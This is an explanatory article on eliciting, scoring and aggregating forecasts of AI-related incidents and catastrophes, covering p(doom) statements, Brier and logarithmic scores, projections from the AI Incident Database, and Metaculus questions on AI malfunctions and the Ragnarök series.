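# Eliciting and tracking forecasts of AI-related incidents and catastrophes

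## What a forecast of an AI disaster is and how it is scored

Forecasts of AI disasters are probabilities that people, and lately language models, assign to future harm from artificial intelligence. The harm may be an accident costing a billion dollars, the death of a tenth of humanity or human extinction. Research institutes, betting sites and small groups of experienced forecasters publish these probabilities, and advocates cite them in arguments over how strictly governments should regulate AI. Some of the best-known figures, however, come from interviews and social media.

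In July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spoke of a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong" (Fortune, 2023). When an interviewer at a conference in September 2025 asked for his "p(doom)", the industry's shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity, he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems to human intentions, was more specific in September 2026, when he backed a colleague who had just resigned with a public warning. He said that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, 2026).

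Amodei gave his figures without defining the event, setting a deadline or naming anyone to decide whether he was right. The rise from 10–20% to 25% may reflect a change of mind, or only a different idea of what counts as going badly. Hubinger named an event and a period, but these details change as other people repeat the figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) restated Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades, although he had named no period. Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) moved Hubinger's deadline to 2030. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that "doom" means extinction to some speakers and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control to others. The strength of the claim is also unclear, because 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside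 an AI laboratory while outsiders hear a safety alarm, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

### The parts of a forecast question

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found the same vagueness in expert predictions about politics and economics. According to Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, he tied each prediction to an objective measure, set a deadline and waited for the outcome. The result is a forecast question, which is a precisely worded question about a future event, with a deadline and rules for deciding the answer, which forecasters call resolution criteria.

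A forecasting question about an AI disaster must specify an event, a severity threshold, a causal link to AI, a deadline and a judge. The threshold is usually a number of deaths or a sum of money. Some questions accept either, such as one from the Forecasting Research Institute with a threshold of 100,000 deaths or 220 billion dollars in damage, so a forecast for that question covers economic damage as well as deaths. The deadline matters because the probability depends on the length of the period. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% in any single year if the risk is constant.

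The causal link is the easiest part of a question to get wrong. Suppose a question asks whether, before 1 January 2031, an event caused by an AI system will kill at least 1,000 people in a certain country, according to a public inquiry. A heatwave then brings down the power grid there, and 3,000 people die. The grid company used AI software to schedule its repairs, but the inquiry blames old transformers, so the answer is No. If the question had said "involving" instead of "caused by", the answer would have been Yes.

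The wording also changes the right forecast. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an infrastructure failure on this scale, and half of such systems will use AI software by then. The right forecast for the "involving" version is then about 10% even if AI never causes a death, and that version is mostly a forecast of how widely companies adopt AI. Real definitions also differ in how they describe AI's role. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, includes alleged harms and near-harms where an AI system "is implicated", according to the definition Shendruk quotes. For a global catastrophe, the Forecasting Research Institute requires AI to be the "proximate cause". Question writers must also decide whether to count a case where a terrorist builds a weapon with a chatbot's help.

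Mistakes in judging whether an event happened matter more when the event is rare. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, note that the betting site Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or in disputed ways, and that one automated procedure for judging questions had an error rate of 1–5%. If a judge wrongly declares Yes in 1% of cases, the results for events with a 1% chance will include about as many false disasters as real ones.

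A question can be precise and easy to judge but still miss what people wanted to know. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters together put the chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040 at 96%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agreed with the number but thought policymakers could learn little from it, because the resolution criteria defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

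### Collecting and combining the answers

Elicitation means getting a person or a model to state a probability. In a public poll, anyone can post a forecast on a website and revise it later. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if the event happens, and the price serves as the probability. A tournament gives many forecasters the same questions for a limited time and rewards the best. In a panel, the same invited experts answer questions in repeated rounds. A small team of forecasters with good track records discusses a question and publishes a joint estimate. Researchers can also ask several language models a question and collect their probabilities.

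Most of these methods produce an aggregate, a single number computed from several forecasts on the same question. The mean is the sum of the forecasts divided by their number. The median is the middle forecast when they are sorted by size, or the average of the middle two. The geometric mean of odds is calculated by converting each forecaster's probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), averaging the logarithms of the odds, and converting the result back to a probability. With only a few forecasters, the three aggregates can differ widely.

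### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Once a question has an answer, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a grade. Let p be the forecast probability, and let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who published it in a weather journal in 1950, is the squared error:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

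logarithmic score = y ln p + (1 − y) ln (1 − p)

It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better.

Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a plausible rule that isn't proper, which scores forecasters by the probability they put on the correct outcome. Under that rule, someone who knows that a fair die has a 17% chance of showing a six would average 0.72 by forecasting 17% and 0.80 by forecasting 5%. Under the logarithmic score, the honest forecast has the better average, at −0.45 compared with −0.54.

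The Brier and logarithmic scores treat small probabilities differently. *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of an event with a true chance of 10%, for which a forecast of 0% has a better expected Brier score (0.100) than a forecast of 25% (0.1125). Under the logarithmic score, the 0% forecast receives minus infinity if the event happens. Metaculus uses logarithmic scores and avoids the infinite penalty by limiting forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

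Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this harsh penalty for low forecasts pushes unsure forecasters towards the top of their range. They are more exact in a footnote, where they say the best answer is the mean of the range. Someone who thinks the chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should answer about 5%. This is an honest probability, although nearly all of it comes from the 10% possibility.

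Averaging Brier scores over a mixed set of questions can also hide skill at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions on coin-flip events and 50 on events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips averages about 0.125. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good on the coin flips averages about 0.1, which is a better score.

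### Why rare events barely test a forecaster

Suppose one forecaster gives an AI disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 5%.

| Forecast | Brier, no disaster | Brier, disaster | Logarithmic, no disaster | Logarithmic, disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | −0.010 | −4.61 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | −0.051 | −3.00 |

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 5% chance, another gives it 1%, and the deadline passes without the event happening. The 1% forecast gets the better Brier score, by 0.0024. But even if 5% was exactly right, the event would not happen 19 times out of 20, and the 1% forecast would score better each time. The result of this one question therefore can't show which forecast was more accurate.

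To estimate how many questions it takes to identify the better forecaster, suppose that one person forecasts 1% and the other 5% on each of a long series of independent questions, and that the true chance is always 1%. The better forecaster's average advantage per question is (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016. The standard deviation of that advantage is 0.08 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.008, which is five times as large. Averaging over N questions divides the standard deviation by √N, so for a 95% chance that the better forecaster leads, N must be about (1.645 × 0.008 / 0.0016)², or nearly 70. Because the number of disasters is always whole, the chance stays above 95% only from about 100 questions on. If the true chance is 5%, the same calculation gives a little over 300 questions, because the number of disasters then varies more. Telling 0.1% from 0.5% takes about ten times as many questions as telling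 1% from 5%.

Seismologists can hope for samples of that size. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) tests scoring rules on events with a one-in-a-thousand chance in each of 2,000 to 20,000 separate bins. It recommends checking, before anyone looks at the outcomes, whether the expected data could distinguish two forecasts. There is no comparable sample of AI disasters, and questions about them are seldom independent. One breakthrough or new law could change the answers to dozens of these questions at once, as a presidential election result does for questions about American politics.

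A forecaster's average score is unreliable when it covers only a few questions, even everyday ones. When Metaculus tried ranking its users by average score, the top users had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. The site now pads any record of fewer than 40 questions up to 40 with imaginary questions that score zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that, if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to outscore the second with 95% confidence under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that consistently overestimating rare events is "simply empirically undetectable".

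Those totals apply only if the two people forecast different events, so that luck on ordinary questions dominates the comparison. If both answered the same questions, their scores would be identical wherever the true chance was above 1%, and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough under either rule. Around a thousand of these would concern events rarer than 1%. That is still far more than anyone can ask about AI disasters, because there are too few events to ask about, but a simulation can supply more.

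Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) did this for language models in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They ran 15 cities in an open-source version of SimCity, stopped each at two points and replayed the future 1,000 times from each point. They used the share of replays in which an event occurred as its true probability. For 940 questions, this probability was at most 5% and averaged 1.5%. All 24 models forecast too high on these questions, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%. Some of this excess comes from the choice of questions, because when the true probability is near zero, an imprecise forecast can be far too high but only slightly too low. The models also saw only a written report on each city, not its complete state. It is unknown how well scores from simulated cities carry over to real disasters.

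### Extinction questions

Waiting does not make a question about human extinction scorable, because nobody would be left to record a Yes. Any score would therefore follow a No, and after a No the lowest forecast always scores best. A forecaster who cared only about the score would do best to say 0% whatever they believed, so the scoring rule is no longer proper. Survivors could judge questions about the death of a tenth of humanity, but deadlines in 2050 or 2100 put those scores decades away.

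A good record of forecasting other events is a weak substitute for a record of forecasting AI disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor compare relying on it to trusting an accurate election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. A Metaculus product manager replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that giving probabilities makes forecasters accountable, because over time others can see who predicts AI progress well. That is true for AI progress, where questions are regularly resolved, but it doesn't establish whether the same people are good at judging the risk of extinction.

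Researchers have looked for indirect tests. Some score forecasters on how well they predict one another's answers. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts for networks of more informative questions about AI risk. Harford suggests that we might learn something about the larger risks from smaller, observable losses of money or life.

### The coherence rule

Forecasts can be checked for consistency before the outcomes are known. If every event that would satisfy question B would also satisfy question A, then B cannot be more probable than A. For example, if AI caused human extinction before 2050, it would also have caused the death of at least a tenth of humanity before 2050, so a forecaster who gives extinction a 3% chance and the death of at least a tenth a 2% chance has made a mistake. The same rule applies to deadlines, since whatever happens by 2030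 has also happened by 2050, and to causes, since a disaster caused by AI also involves AI.

The rule applies only when one question contains the other. An event can pass a threshold in deaths without passing one in dollars, and a question about a single event differs from one about a year's total harm. Following the rule also doesn't show that a forecaster is accurate, since someone who answers 50% to every question never breaks it. If different people answered the two questions, the aggregate forecasts can break the rule even when each person's forecasts follow it.

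## Projecting the number of incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database

Smaller harms from AI, such as deepfake scams, robotaxi collisions and court filings with invented citations, are frequent enough that statisticians can extrapolate from past counts instead of asking people for probabilities. AI disasters are too rare for this method. In November 2025, a small team extrapolated from the AI Incident Database, which dates from 2020, and concluded that the number of incidents recorded each year could be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030.

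### What counts as one incident

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the database, and anyone can submit a news article or other document to it. Editors attach each document, called a "report", to an existing incident or create a new one, so one incident can have dozens of reports. By January 2026, they had collected and annotated more than 5,000 reports by hand on what the database's founder, Sean McGregor, called "a tight budget" in *Funding the AIID* (2026).

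The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the editors' current rules. The alleged harm or near harm may be to people, property or the environment. To decide whether AI was implicated, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. For a near harm, something outside the system must have prevented the damage. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually doesn't. Editors normally leave out failed laboratory tests and routine outages, and they add a later lawsuit to the original incident's record.

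Incidents vary widely in size. Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, which the database counts as one incident. It counts two scams in Florida, in which criminals sent owners AI-generated pictures of their missing dogs, as two incidents. The database's rules have also changed. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a separate category for risks that had not yet caused harm. It also proposed the label "variant" for repeated, similar incidents, because some AI systems would produce so many of them.

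The number of incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database stayed below 100 a year until 2022. It reached 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Totals for past years keep changing as editors add older cases.

### How the projection works

The projection, *AI Incident Forecasting*, won first place among more than 35 entries in a forecasting hackathon held by Apart Research and BlueDot Impact, two AI safety organisations. The team counted the incidents in each year from the 1990s to 2025. Because 2025 was incomplete, they divided its count by the share of a year's incidents that the database had usually contained by the same month. For example, if that share were 60% by August, 180 incidents by then would become 300 for the year.

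They then fitted a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of independent events. Without its smaller adjustments, the model is:

ln μ(t) = a + b t + c max(0, t − 2021)

Here μ(t) is the expected number of incidents in year t, and a, b and c are fitted to the data. The last term is zero up to 2021 and allows faster growth afterwards. Because the equation gives the logarithm of the expected number, that number grows by a constant factor each year, e^b before 2021 and e^(b + c) afterwards. The team gave recent years more weight and corrected the curve to prevent dips. Their median forecasts grow by about 44% a year, doubling in a little under two years.

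The team used a second regression to split each total among seven risk domains defined by researchers at MIT. They gave extra weight to domains whose share had recently jumped, and did not let any domain shrink from one forecast year to the next. The team projects that incidents of malicious use will rise from 83 in 2024 to 691 in 2030, misinformation from 40 to 419, and failures of AI systems themselves from 40 to 206.

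To estimate the uncertainty, the team simulated many possible futures, varying the fitted growth, the random scatter in the counts and the shares of the domains. In 90% of the simulations, the total for 2030 was between roughly 1,250 and 2,500. Chance alone would give a much narrower range. If the expected total were exactly 1,902, a Poisson count would have a standard deviation of √1902, or about 44, and 90% of outcomes would be within about 72 of that total.

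| Year | Recorded, team's dataset | Recorded, Stanford HAI | Projected median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | – | – |
| 2023 | 149 | – | – |
| 2024 | 215 | 233 | – |
| 2025 | – | 362 | 302 |
| 2026 | – | – | 438 |
| 2027 | – | – | 628 |
| 2028 | – | – | 907 |
| 2029 | – | – | 1,318 |
| 2030 | – | – | 1,902 |

The "6 to 11 times" increase comes from dividing the 2030 forecast of 1,250 to 2,500 incidents by 215. The team described 215 as the figure for 2025, but their own table gives it as the total for 2024 and estimates 302 for 2025. The increase is about 4 to 8 times if measured from 302, and about 3.5 to 7 times if measured from the 362 incidents that Stanford HAI counted for 2025. The forecast for 2030 stays the same, but "6 to 11 times" covers six years of growth rather than five.

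### How well it has done so far

The team tested the model by forecasting 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time using only data from earlier years. It forecast 91, 120 and 204 incidents, and the actual totals were 98, 149 and 215. Its average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for a simple rule that multiplied the average of the previous three years by recent growth. The simple rule was closer in 2022 and 2023, but its 2024 forecast of 160 was far enough off to make its average error higher.

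These tests provide little evidence about the projection's accuracy for 2030, because there were only three and each looked one year ahead. The team also used the same three years to set the width of the uncertainty range, widening it until all three totals fell inside. Even without this adjustment, three correct results would be weak evidence. A true 90% range would contain all three independent results 73% of the time, and a range that was right only 70% of the time would still do so 34% of the time.

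The first real result was again higher than the forecast. Stanford HAI reported 362 incidents for 2025, 20% more than the projected 302. Part of the gap may come from the data, since the team's total for 2024 was 8% below Stanford HAI's. Reducing the 2025 figure by the same proportion gives 334, which is still 11% above the forecast. At least 37 of the 148 incidents that editors added between May and July 2026 happened in 2025, which brings that year's total close to 400.

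There is no full count for 2026 yet. The database added 466 incidents in the twelve months from August 2025 to July 2026, starting at number 1153, in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025), and ending at 1618. This is close to the 438 incidents projected for 2026, but many of them date from earlier years.

The 2030 total would fall inside the projected range if annual incidents grew by between 28% and 47% a year from the 362 in 2025. They grew by 55% from 2024 to 2025. If that rate continued, the 2030 total would be about 3,300, well above the range.

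The forecasts for individual domains were less accurate in their first year. The team expected misinformation incidents to rise from 40 to 64 in 2025, and discrimination and toxicity incidents to rise from 26 to 37. Reports of misinformation and discrimination fell that year, according to the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026). Malicious use had grown the most, eightfold since 2022.

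Some of these movements could come from how incidents are labeled. MIT's incident tracker now uses a language model to assign incidents to domains. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot study in which the best models agreed with a consensus of two experts about as well as the experts had agreed with each other. The study covered only ten incidents, so one changed label moved the domain score by ten percentage points.

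### More harm or more reporting

The number of recorded incidents is the number of harmful events multiplied by the share that reaches the database. The total alone isn't enough to work out either one, as the hypothetical figures below show.

| | Harmful events | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Next year, if harm doubles | 4,000 | 10% | 400 |
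| Next year, if reporting doubles | 2,000 | 20% | 400 |
| Next year, if harm falls and reporting triples | 1,500 | 30% | 450 |

A Poisson regression fitted to the last column would show rapid growth in every case. If harm and the recorded share each grew by 20% a year, recorded incidents would grow by 44% a year. After five years, there would be about six times as many records but only two and a half times as much harm.

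Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. The number of entries also depends on what the editors search for. In his summer 2026 roundup, Atherton (2026) wrote that manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo had led him to search the local press and work backwards. As a result, 14 of the 25 new entries on political influence campaigns concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million inhabitants. He warned readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

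The number of recorded incidents also depends on how much work the editors can do. To record 1,902 incidents in a year, they would have to add about four times as many as they did in the twelve months to July 2026. Automation could make that possible, but it would also change what the count measures. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in a feed of more than 150,000 news articles a day, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor showed 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database had for all of 2025. The OECD also notes that incidents have received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

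Even a perfect count of harm would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous to use, because the number of users is growing too. Aviation accounts for growth in use by measuring deaths per passenger mile, which have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database, whose founders took air safety as a model. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much people use AI.

The team acknowledged many of these limits. They said they were forecasting recorded incidents, not all AI harm, and that one person had compiled half of the reports, which could favour some domains over others. Their model does not account for future laws and sets no upper limit on incidents, although they expected incidents to level off once people had fully adopted AI. They thought European rules would first raise the count by improving detection and later reduce severe failures. They proposed using media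 coverage to estimate how much harm goes unreported. They still recommended that governments concentrate on malicious use, misinformation and system failures, although this ranking depends on the same uneven reporting.

### Why small incidents say little about catastrophes

The projection gives the number of incidents but not their severity. If none of the first 1,600 incidents passed some threshold of severity, the chance that any one incident passes it could still be as high as 0.19%, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 1,600. With 1,902 incidents in 2030, the data would be compatible with a rate of anywhere from zero to about 3.6 such events a year. This calculation also assumes that large disasters have the same causes as small ones. A catastrophe might instead come from abilities that earlier AI systems lacked, in which case even thousands of earlier incidents,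 such as fake celebrity advertisements, would give no warning of it.

Severity ratings might help connect small harms with large ones, but they are hard to produce. In the MIT pilot, the two experts' agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some entries also involve disasters that AI did not cause. One concerns Google's earthquake alert system, which reportedly underestimated the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The earthquake killed tens of thousands, but the entry does not establish how many of them a correct warning would have saved. Forecasters therefore rely mostly on judgement for larger disasters.

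### Forecast questions based on incident counts

Forecasting platforms have made little use of either source. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, the creator of the market *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* decided the answers personally. A commenter found the criteria too vague and suggested using the OECD monitor or another incident collection instead.

The public forecasting site Good Judgment Open used the OECD monitor for a question from the drug company Roche. *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) asked how many the monitor would record in healthcare, drugs and biotechnology from February to May 2026. The total for the same months was 59 in 2024 and 103 in 2025. Soon after the question opened, forecasters gave a 72.5% chance that the total would be between 105 and 134. The judge only had to add four monthly figures from the OECD's chart, but a change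 in the monitor's news sources or software could change the total even if nothing changed in healthcare.

No public question appears to use the AI Incident Database's yearly total, which would be harder to judge. A question asking whether there were more than 380 incidents in 2025 would have resolved No on Stanford HAI's figure, but Yes after editors added entries in mid-2026. The resolution criteria would need to set the date for downloading the data and specify whether to count events that happened in 2025 or entries added that year.

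## Metaculus: a public poll on AI malfunctions and catastrophes

Metaculus is a website where anyone can open an account and forecast public events. Some of its questions are about AI disasters too rare to project from incident counts, ranging from a malfunction that kills 100 people to the death of 95% of humanity. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, forecasters compete for medals, places on yearly accuracy leaderboards and, in tournaments, cash prizes. They don't stake money.

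### How the site scores and combines forecasts

Metaculus bases its two main scores, Baseline and Peer, on the logarithmic scoring rule. The Baseline score compares a forecast with a forecast of 50%. A forecast of 80% earns 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it doesn't. The Peer score is the average difference between one person's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100, so the Peer scores on a question always add up to zero. Each forecast counts in proportion to how long it stood.

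To combine the forecasts, Metaculus keeps only the latest one from each person and ranks them from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest. Each forecast then gets a weight that grows with its rank:

w(n) ∝ e^√n

The community forecast is a weighted median, with half of the total weight on either side. Newer forecasts get more weight, and bots don't count by default. With 41 active forecasters, the newest forecast has more than 200 times the weight of the oldest, and the newest seven hold half of the total weight. With 468, the newest 28 hold half. Metaculus wants the community forecast to follow big changes of opinion without reacting sharply to every outlier, but the weighting also lets a few recent forecasters move a forecast that hundreds of people contributed to.

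A forecaster's track record has no effect on these weights. Metaculus used to calculate a second aggregate that gave more weight to people with better records, but retired it in November 2024. On questions that resolved in 2021, the second aggregate was only slightly more accurate than the community forecast, with a Brier score of 0.107 compared with 0.108.

### Two questions about AI malfunctions

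Metaculus has two questions that begin *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*. The first has a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in economic damage (in 2021 dollars), and the second has a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion.

| Threshold | Date | Community forecast | Middle half of forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths or 1 billion dollars | January 2025 | 80% | 67–85% | 136 |
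| 100 deaths or 1 billion dollars | Autumn 2025 | 80% | – | 141 |
| 1,000 deaths or 200 billion dollars | December 2024 | 25% | 8–60% | 37 |
| 1,000 deaths or 200 billion dollars | Autumn 2025 | 40% | – | 41 |

The word "malfunction" was added late. In August 2021, the draft in *What could small scale disasters from AI look like?* asked about any event "precipitated by AI". The aim was to find early accidents that would support the view that it is hard to keep AI acting as humans intend. One reader suggested Boeing's MCAS, the flight-control software blamed for more than 100 deaths, but wondered how much of it was AI.

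The final resolution criteria require an AI system to behave unexpectedly. They exclude disasters that a person ordered the AI to cause, although some markets on the betting site Manifold include deliberate attacks. They also exclude disasters that result from human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system. Suppose an AI system sets drug doses for a chain of hospitals, and a fault kills 120 patients. The question would resolve Yes if the staff had supervised the system properly, but No if they had switched off the alarms. Inquiries into large accidents often find such human failures, so the 80% is partly a forecast of how strictly Metaculus will apply the negligence clause.

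Subtracting the second forecast from the first gives the chance that malfunctions will pass the lower threshold before 2032 but never the higher one. This was 80% − 25% = 55% at the start of 2025 and 80% − 40% = 40% by the autumn. Nobody forecast these differences directly, and at least 100 of the 141 people who had answered the first question by autumn 2025 had not answered the second.

The two answers also imply a surprisingly high share of very large disasters. If such disasters happened independently and at a constant rate, an 80% chance of at least one before the deadline would mean about 1.6 expected, and a 40% chance would mean about 0.5. Nearly a third of the malfunctions that passed the lower threshold would then pass the higher one too, although its dollar figure is 200 times as large. This may be because people who expect very large disasters were more likely to answer the second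 question.

By autumn 2025, Metaculus's forecast for the second question had risen from 25% to 40%, and only four more people had answered it. The newest four of the 41 forecasts carry almost a third of the weight, so they could account for much of the rise, although earlier forecasters may also have changed their minds. A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) had already listed the 25% among the inputs to a forecast about AI.

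### Multiplying the Ragnarök forecasts

For larger disasters, Metaculus has a chain of questions called the Ragnarök series, after the end of the world in Norse myth. It begins with Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, which counts a fall of that size within any period of five years, from any cause. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) then asks for a conditional forecast, the probability that AI will be the cause if such a global catastrophe occurs. The catastrophe must result principally from the deployment of AI systems. Multiplying the two gives the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI:

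P(AI catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause, if there is a catastrophe)

In early 2025, the community forecasts were 33% and 40%, so the product was 13.2%. The formula is correct for one person's beliefs, but the product of two medians may not match the belief of anyone in the group, as the following example with three imaginary forecasters shows.

| | Global catastrophe | AI is the cause, if there is one | Product |
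|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Ben | 33% | 10% | 3.3% |
| Carla | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| Median | 33% | 40% | 4.5% |

The medians are the same as on Metaculus and also multiply to 13.2%, but two of the three forecasters think the risk is below 5%, and the median of their own products is 4.5%. If Anna had given AI a 10% chance of being the cause, Ben 40% and Carla 90%, the medians would not have changed, but the average of the three products would have risen from 10.6% to 22.6%. The result depends on whether the people who expect a catastrophe also expect AI to cause it, and the two medians don't show this. Some people on Metaculus also answer only one of the questions, so they have no product.

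Forecasters disagreed widely on each question. In early 2025, the lower quartiles of the weighted forecasts were 14% and 15%, and the upper quartiles were 52% and 75%. Multiplying the lower quartiles gives about 2%, and multiplying the upper quartiles gives 39%. These products are not the quartiles of people's beliefs about AI catastrophe, for the same reason that 13.2% is not the median. If the answers to the two questions were unrelated, only about one forecaster in 16 would be in the lowest quarter on both. The range from 2% to 39% still gives a better idea of the disagreement than 13.2% does.

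A third question is whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the population by at least 95% within 25 years. The answers have changed a great deal.

| Date | Global catastrophe by 2100 | AI is the cause | At least 95% die | First two multiplied | All three multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 68% | 11% | 7.5% |
| Early 2025 | 33% | 40% | 50% | 13% | 6.6% |
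| October 2025 | 35% | – | 30% | – | – |
| Mid-2026 | 35% (October 2025) | 25% | 30% | 9% | 2.6% |

Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* reported a 68% forecast for the last step in October 2024, from 226 forecasters. According to Metaculus, the forecast was 22% by August 2025 and had risen to 30% by October, with 304 forecasters. It was still 30% in mid-2026, with 329 forecasters. At that point Metaculus also showed a 25% chance that AI would be the cause of a global catastrophe, based on 468 forecasters. Over the whole period, the product of all three fell by almost two thirds.

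It is hard to tell whether people became less worried or different people answered. With 226 forecasters, the newest 19 hold about half of the weight, so 20 new visitors who all answered 20% could bring the community forecast down to 20% even if nobody else changed their forecast. The result also depends on whether one uses the median or the mean. In October 2024, the last step had a median of 68% and a mean of 60%. Earlier that year, Tamay's page showed a median of 35% and a mean of 40.2% for the question on AI as the cause.

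Other chains of Metaculus questions lead to different numbers. In early 2025, forecasters put the existential risk from AI at 50% if general AI arrived between 2025 and 2030, falling to 8% if it arrived between 2060 and 2100. In mid-2026, forecasters gave a 25% chance of general AI by March 2029. Multiplying 25% by 50% gives a 12.5% risk from early arrival alone. But when asked directly in early 2025, forecasters gave a 2% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people. Existential risk usually includes permanent disasters that leave more people alive, which could explain part of the gap. The rest may come from multiplying forecasts that different people made at different times.

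The chances of a global catastrophe from separate causes can add up to more than the chance of at least one catastrophe, because more than one could occur. As a commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* pointed out, a nuclear war could cause one in 2030 and an engineered disease another in 2060.

### Old forecasts and conditional questions

A flat line on a Metaculus graph can mean that forecasters have looked at the news and kept their view, or that nobody has returned to the question. The weighting doesn't distinguish between the two, because it depends on the order of the forecasts, not their age. If nobody answers a question for two years, the newest forecast still keeps its large weight.

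This may have happened to a Ragnarök question about when a catastrophe would occur, if one did. Its median stayed between 2035 and 2037 for more than a year up to early 2025, while few new forecasts came in. Similarly, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2021) gave a 23.9% chance in January 2025 that a catastrophe from "other risk", meaning causes outside the series' main categories, would kill at least 95% of humanity, based on 30 forecasters. In October, with 34 forecasters, it was still 23.9%. The new forecasters may have answered on both sides of the median and left it in place, so the unchanged number doesn't prove that the older forecasters still agreed with it.

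Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* announced a button for confirming an old forecast without changing it. By default, the site now also withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it, which is about a year for the malfunction questions. The main Ragnarök questions opened in October 2018 and close in January 2100, so a forecast made today could stand until early 2035 without anyone reviewing it.

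Automatic withdrawal can also move the combined forecast when there is no news. Metaculus gives the example of three people who forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, with a median of 60%. When the second person withdraws, the median drops to 50%, although neither of the others has changed their mind. *Kairosis* (2024) describes another remedy, a statistical method that estimates when the forecasts on a question last shifted and gives the most weight to those made since. The method beat standard ways of combining forecasts on geopolitical questions, but it needs enough new forecasts to detect a shift.

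Conditional questions often attract few forecasters. Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) asks whether the policy response would be insufficient. In December 2024, it had 22 forecasters and a community forecast of 69%, with the middle half of forecasts between 60% and 78%. The Forecasting Research Institute posted questions from its *Conditional Trees* study to Metaculus, and these had received little attention by early 2025.

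Forecasters get little reward for answering these conditional questions, because Metaculus annuls a question and scores nobody if its condition doesn't come true. The community forecasts a 35% chance of a global catastrophe, which implies a 65% chance that the question about AI as the cause will be annulled. The question about 95% of humanity has roughly a 9% chance of being scored.

### Do more forecasters make the number better?

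In *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, tested whether community forecasts were more accurate on questions with more forecasters. He used 626 yes-or-no questions that ran for less than a year, and took the community forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life to limit the effect of late news. Each doubling of the number of forecasters was associated with a Brier score 0.012 lower (better). The 95% confidence interval ran from an improvement of 0.026 to a worsening of 0.002, so the data are just compatible with no effect.

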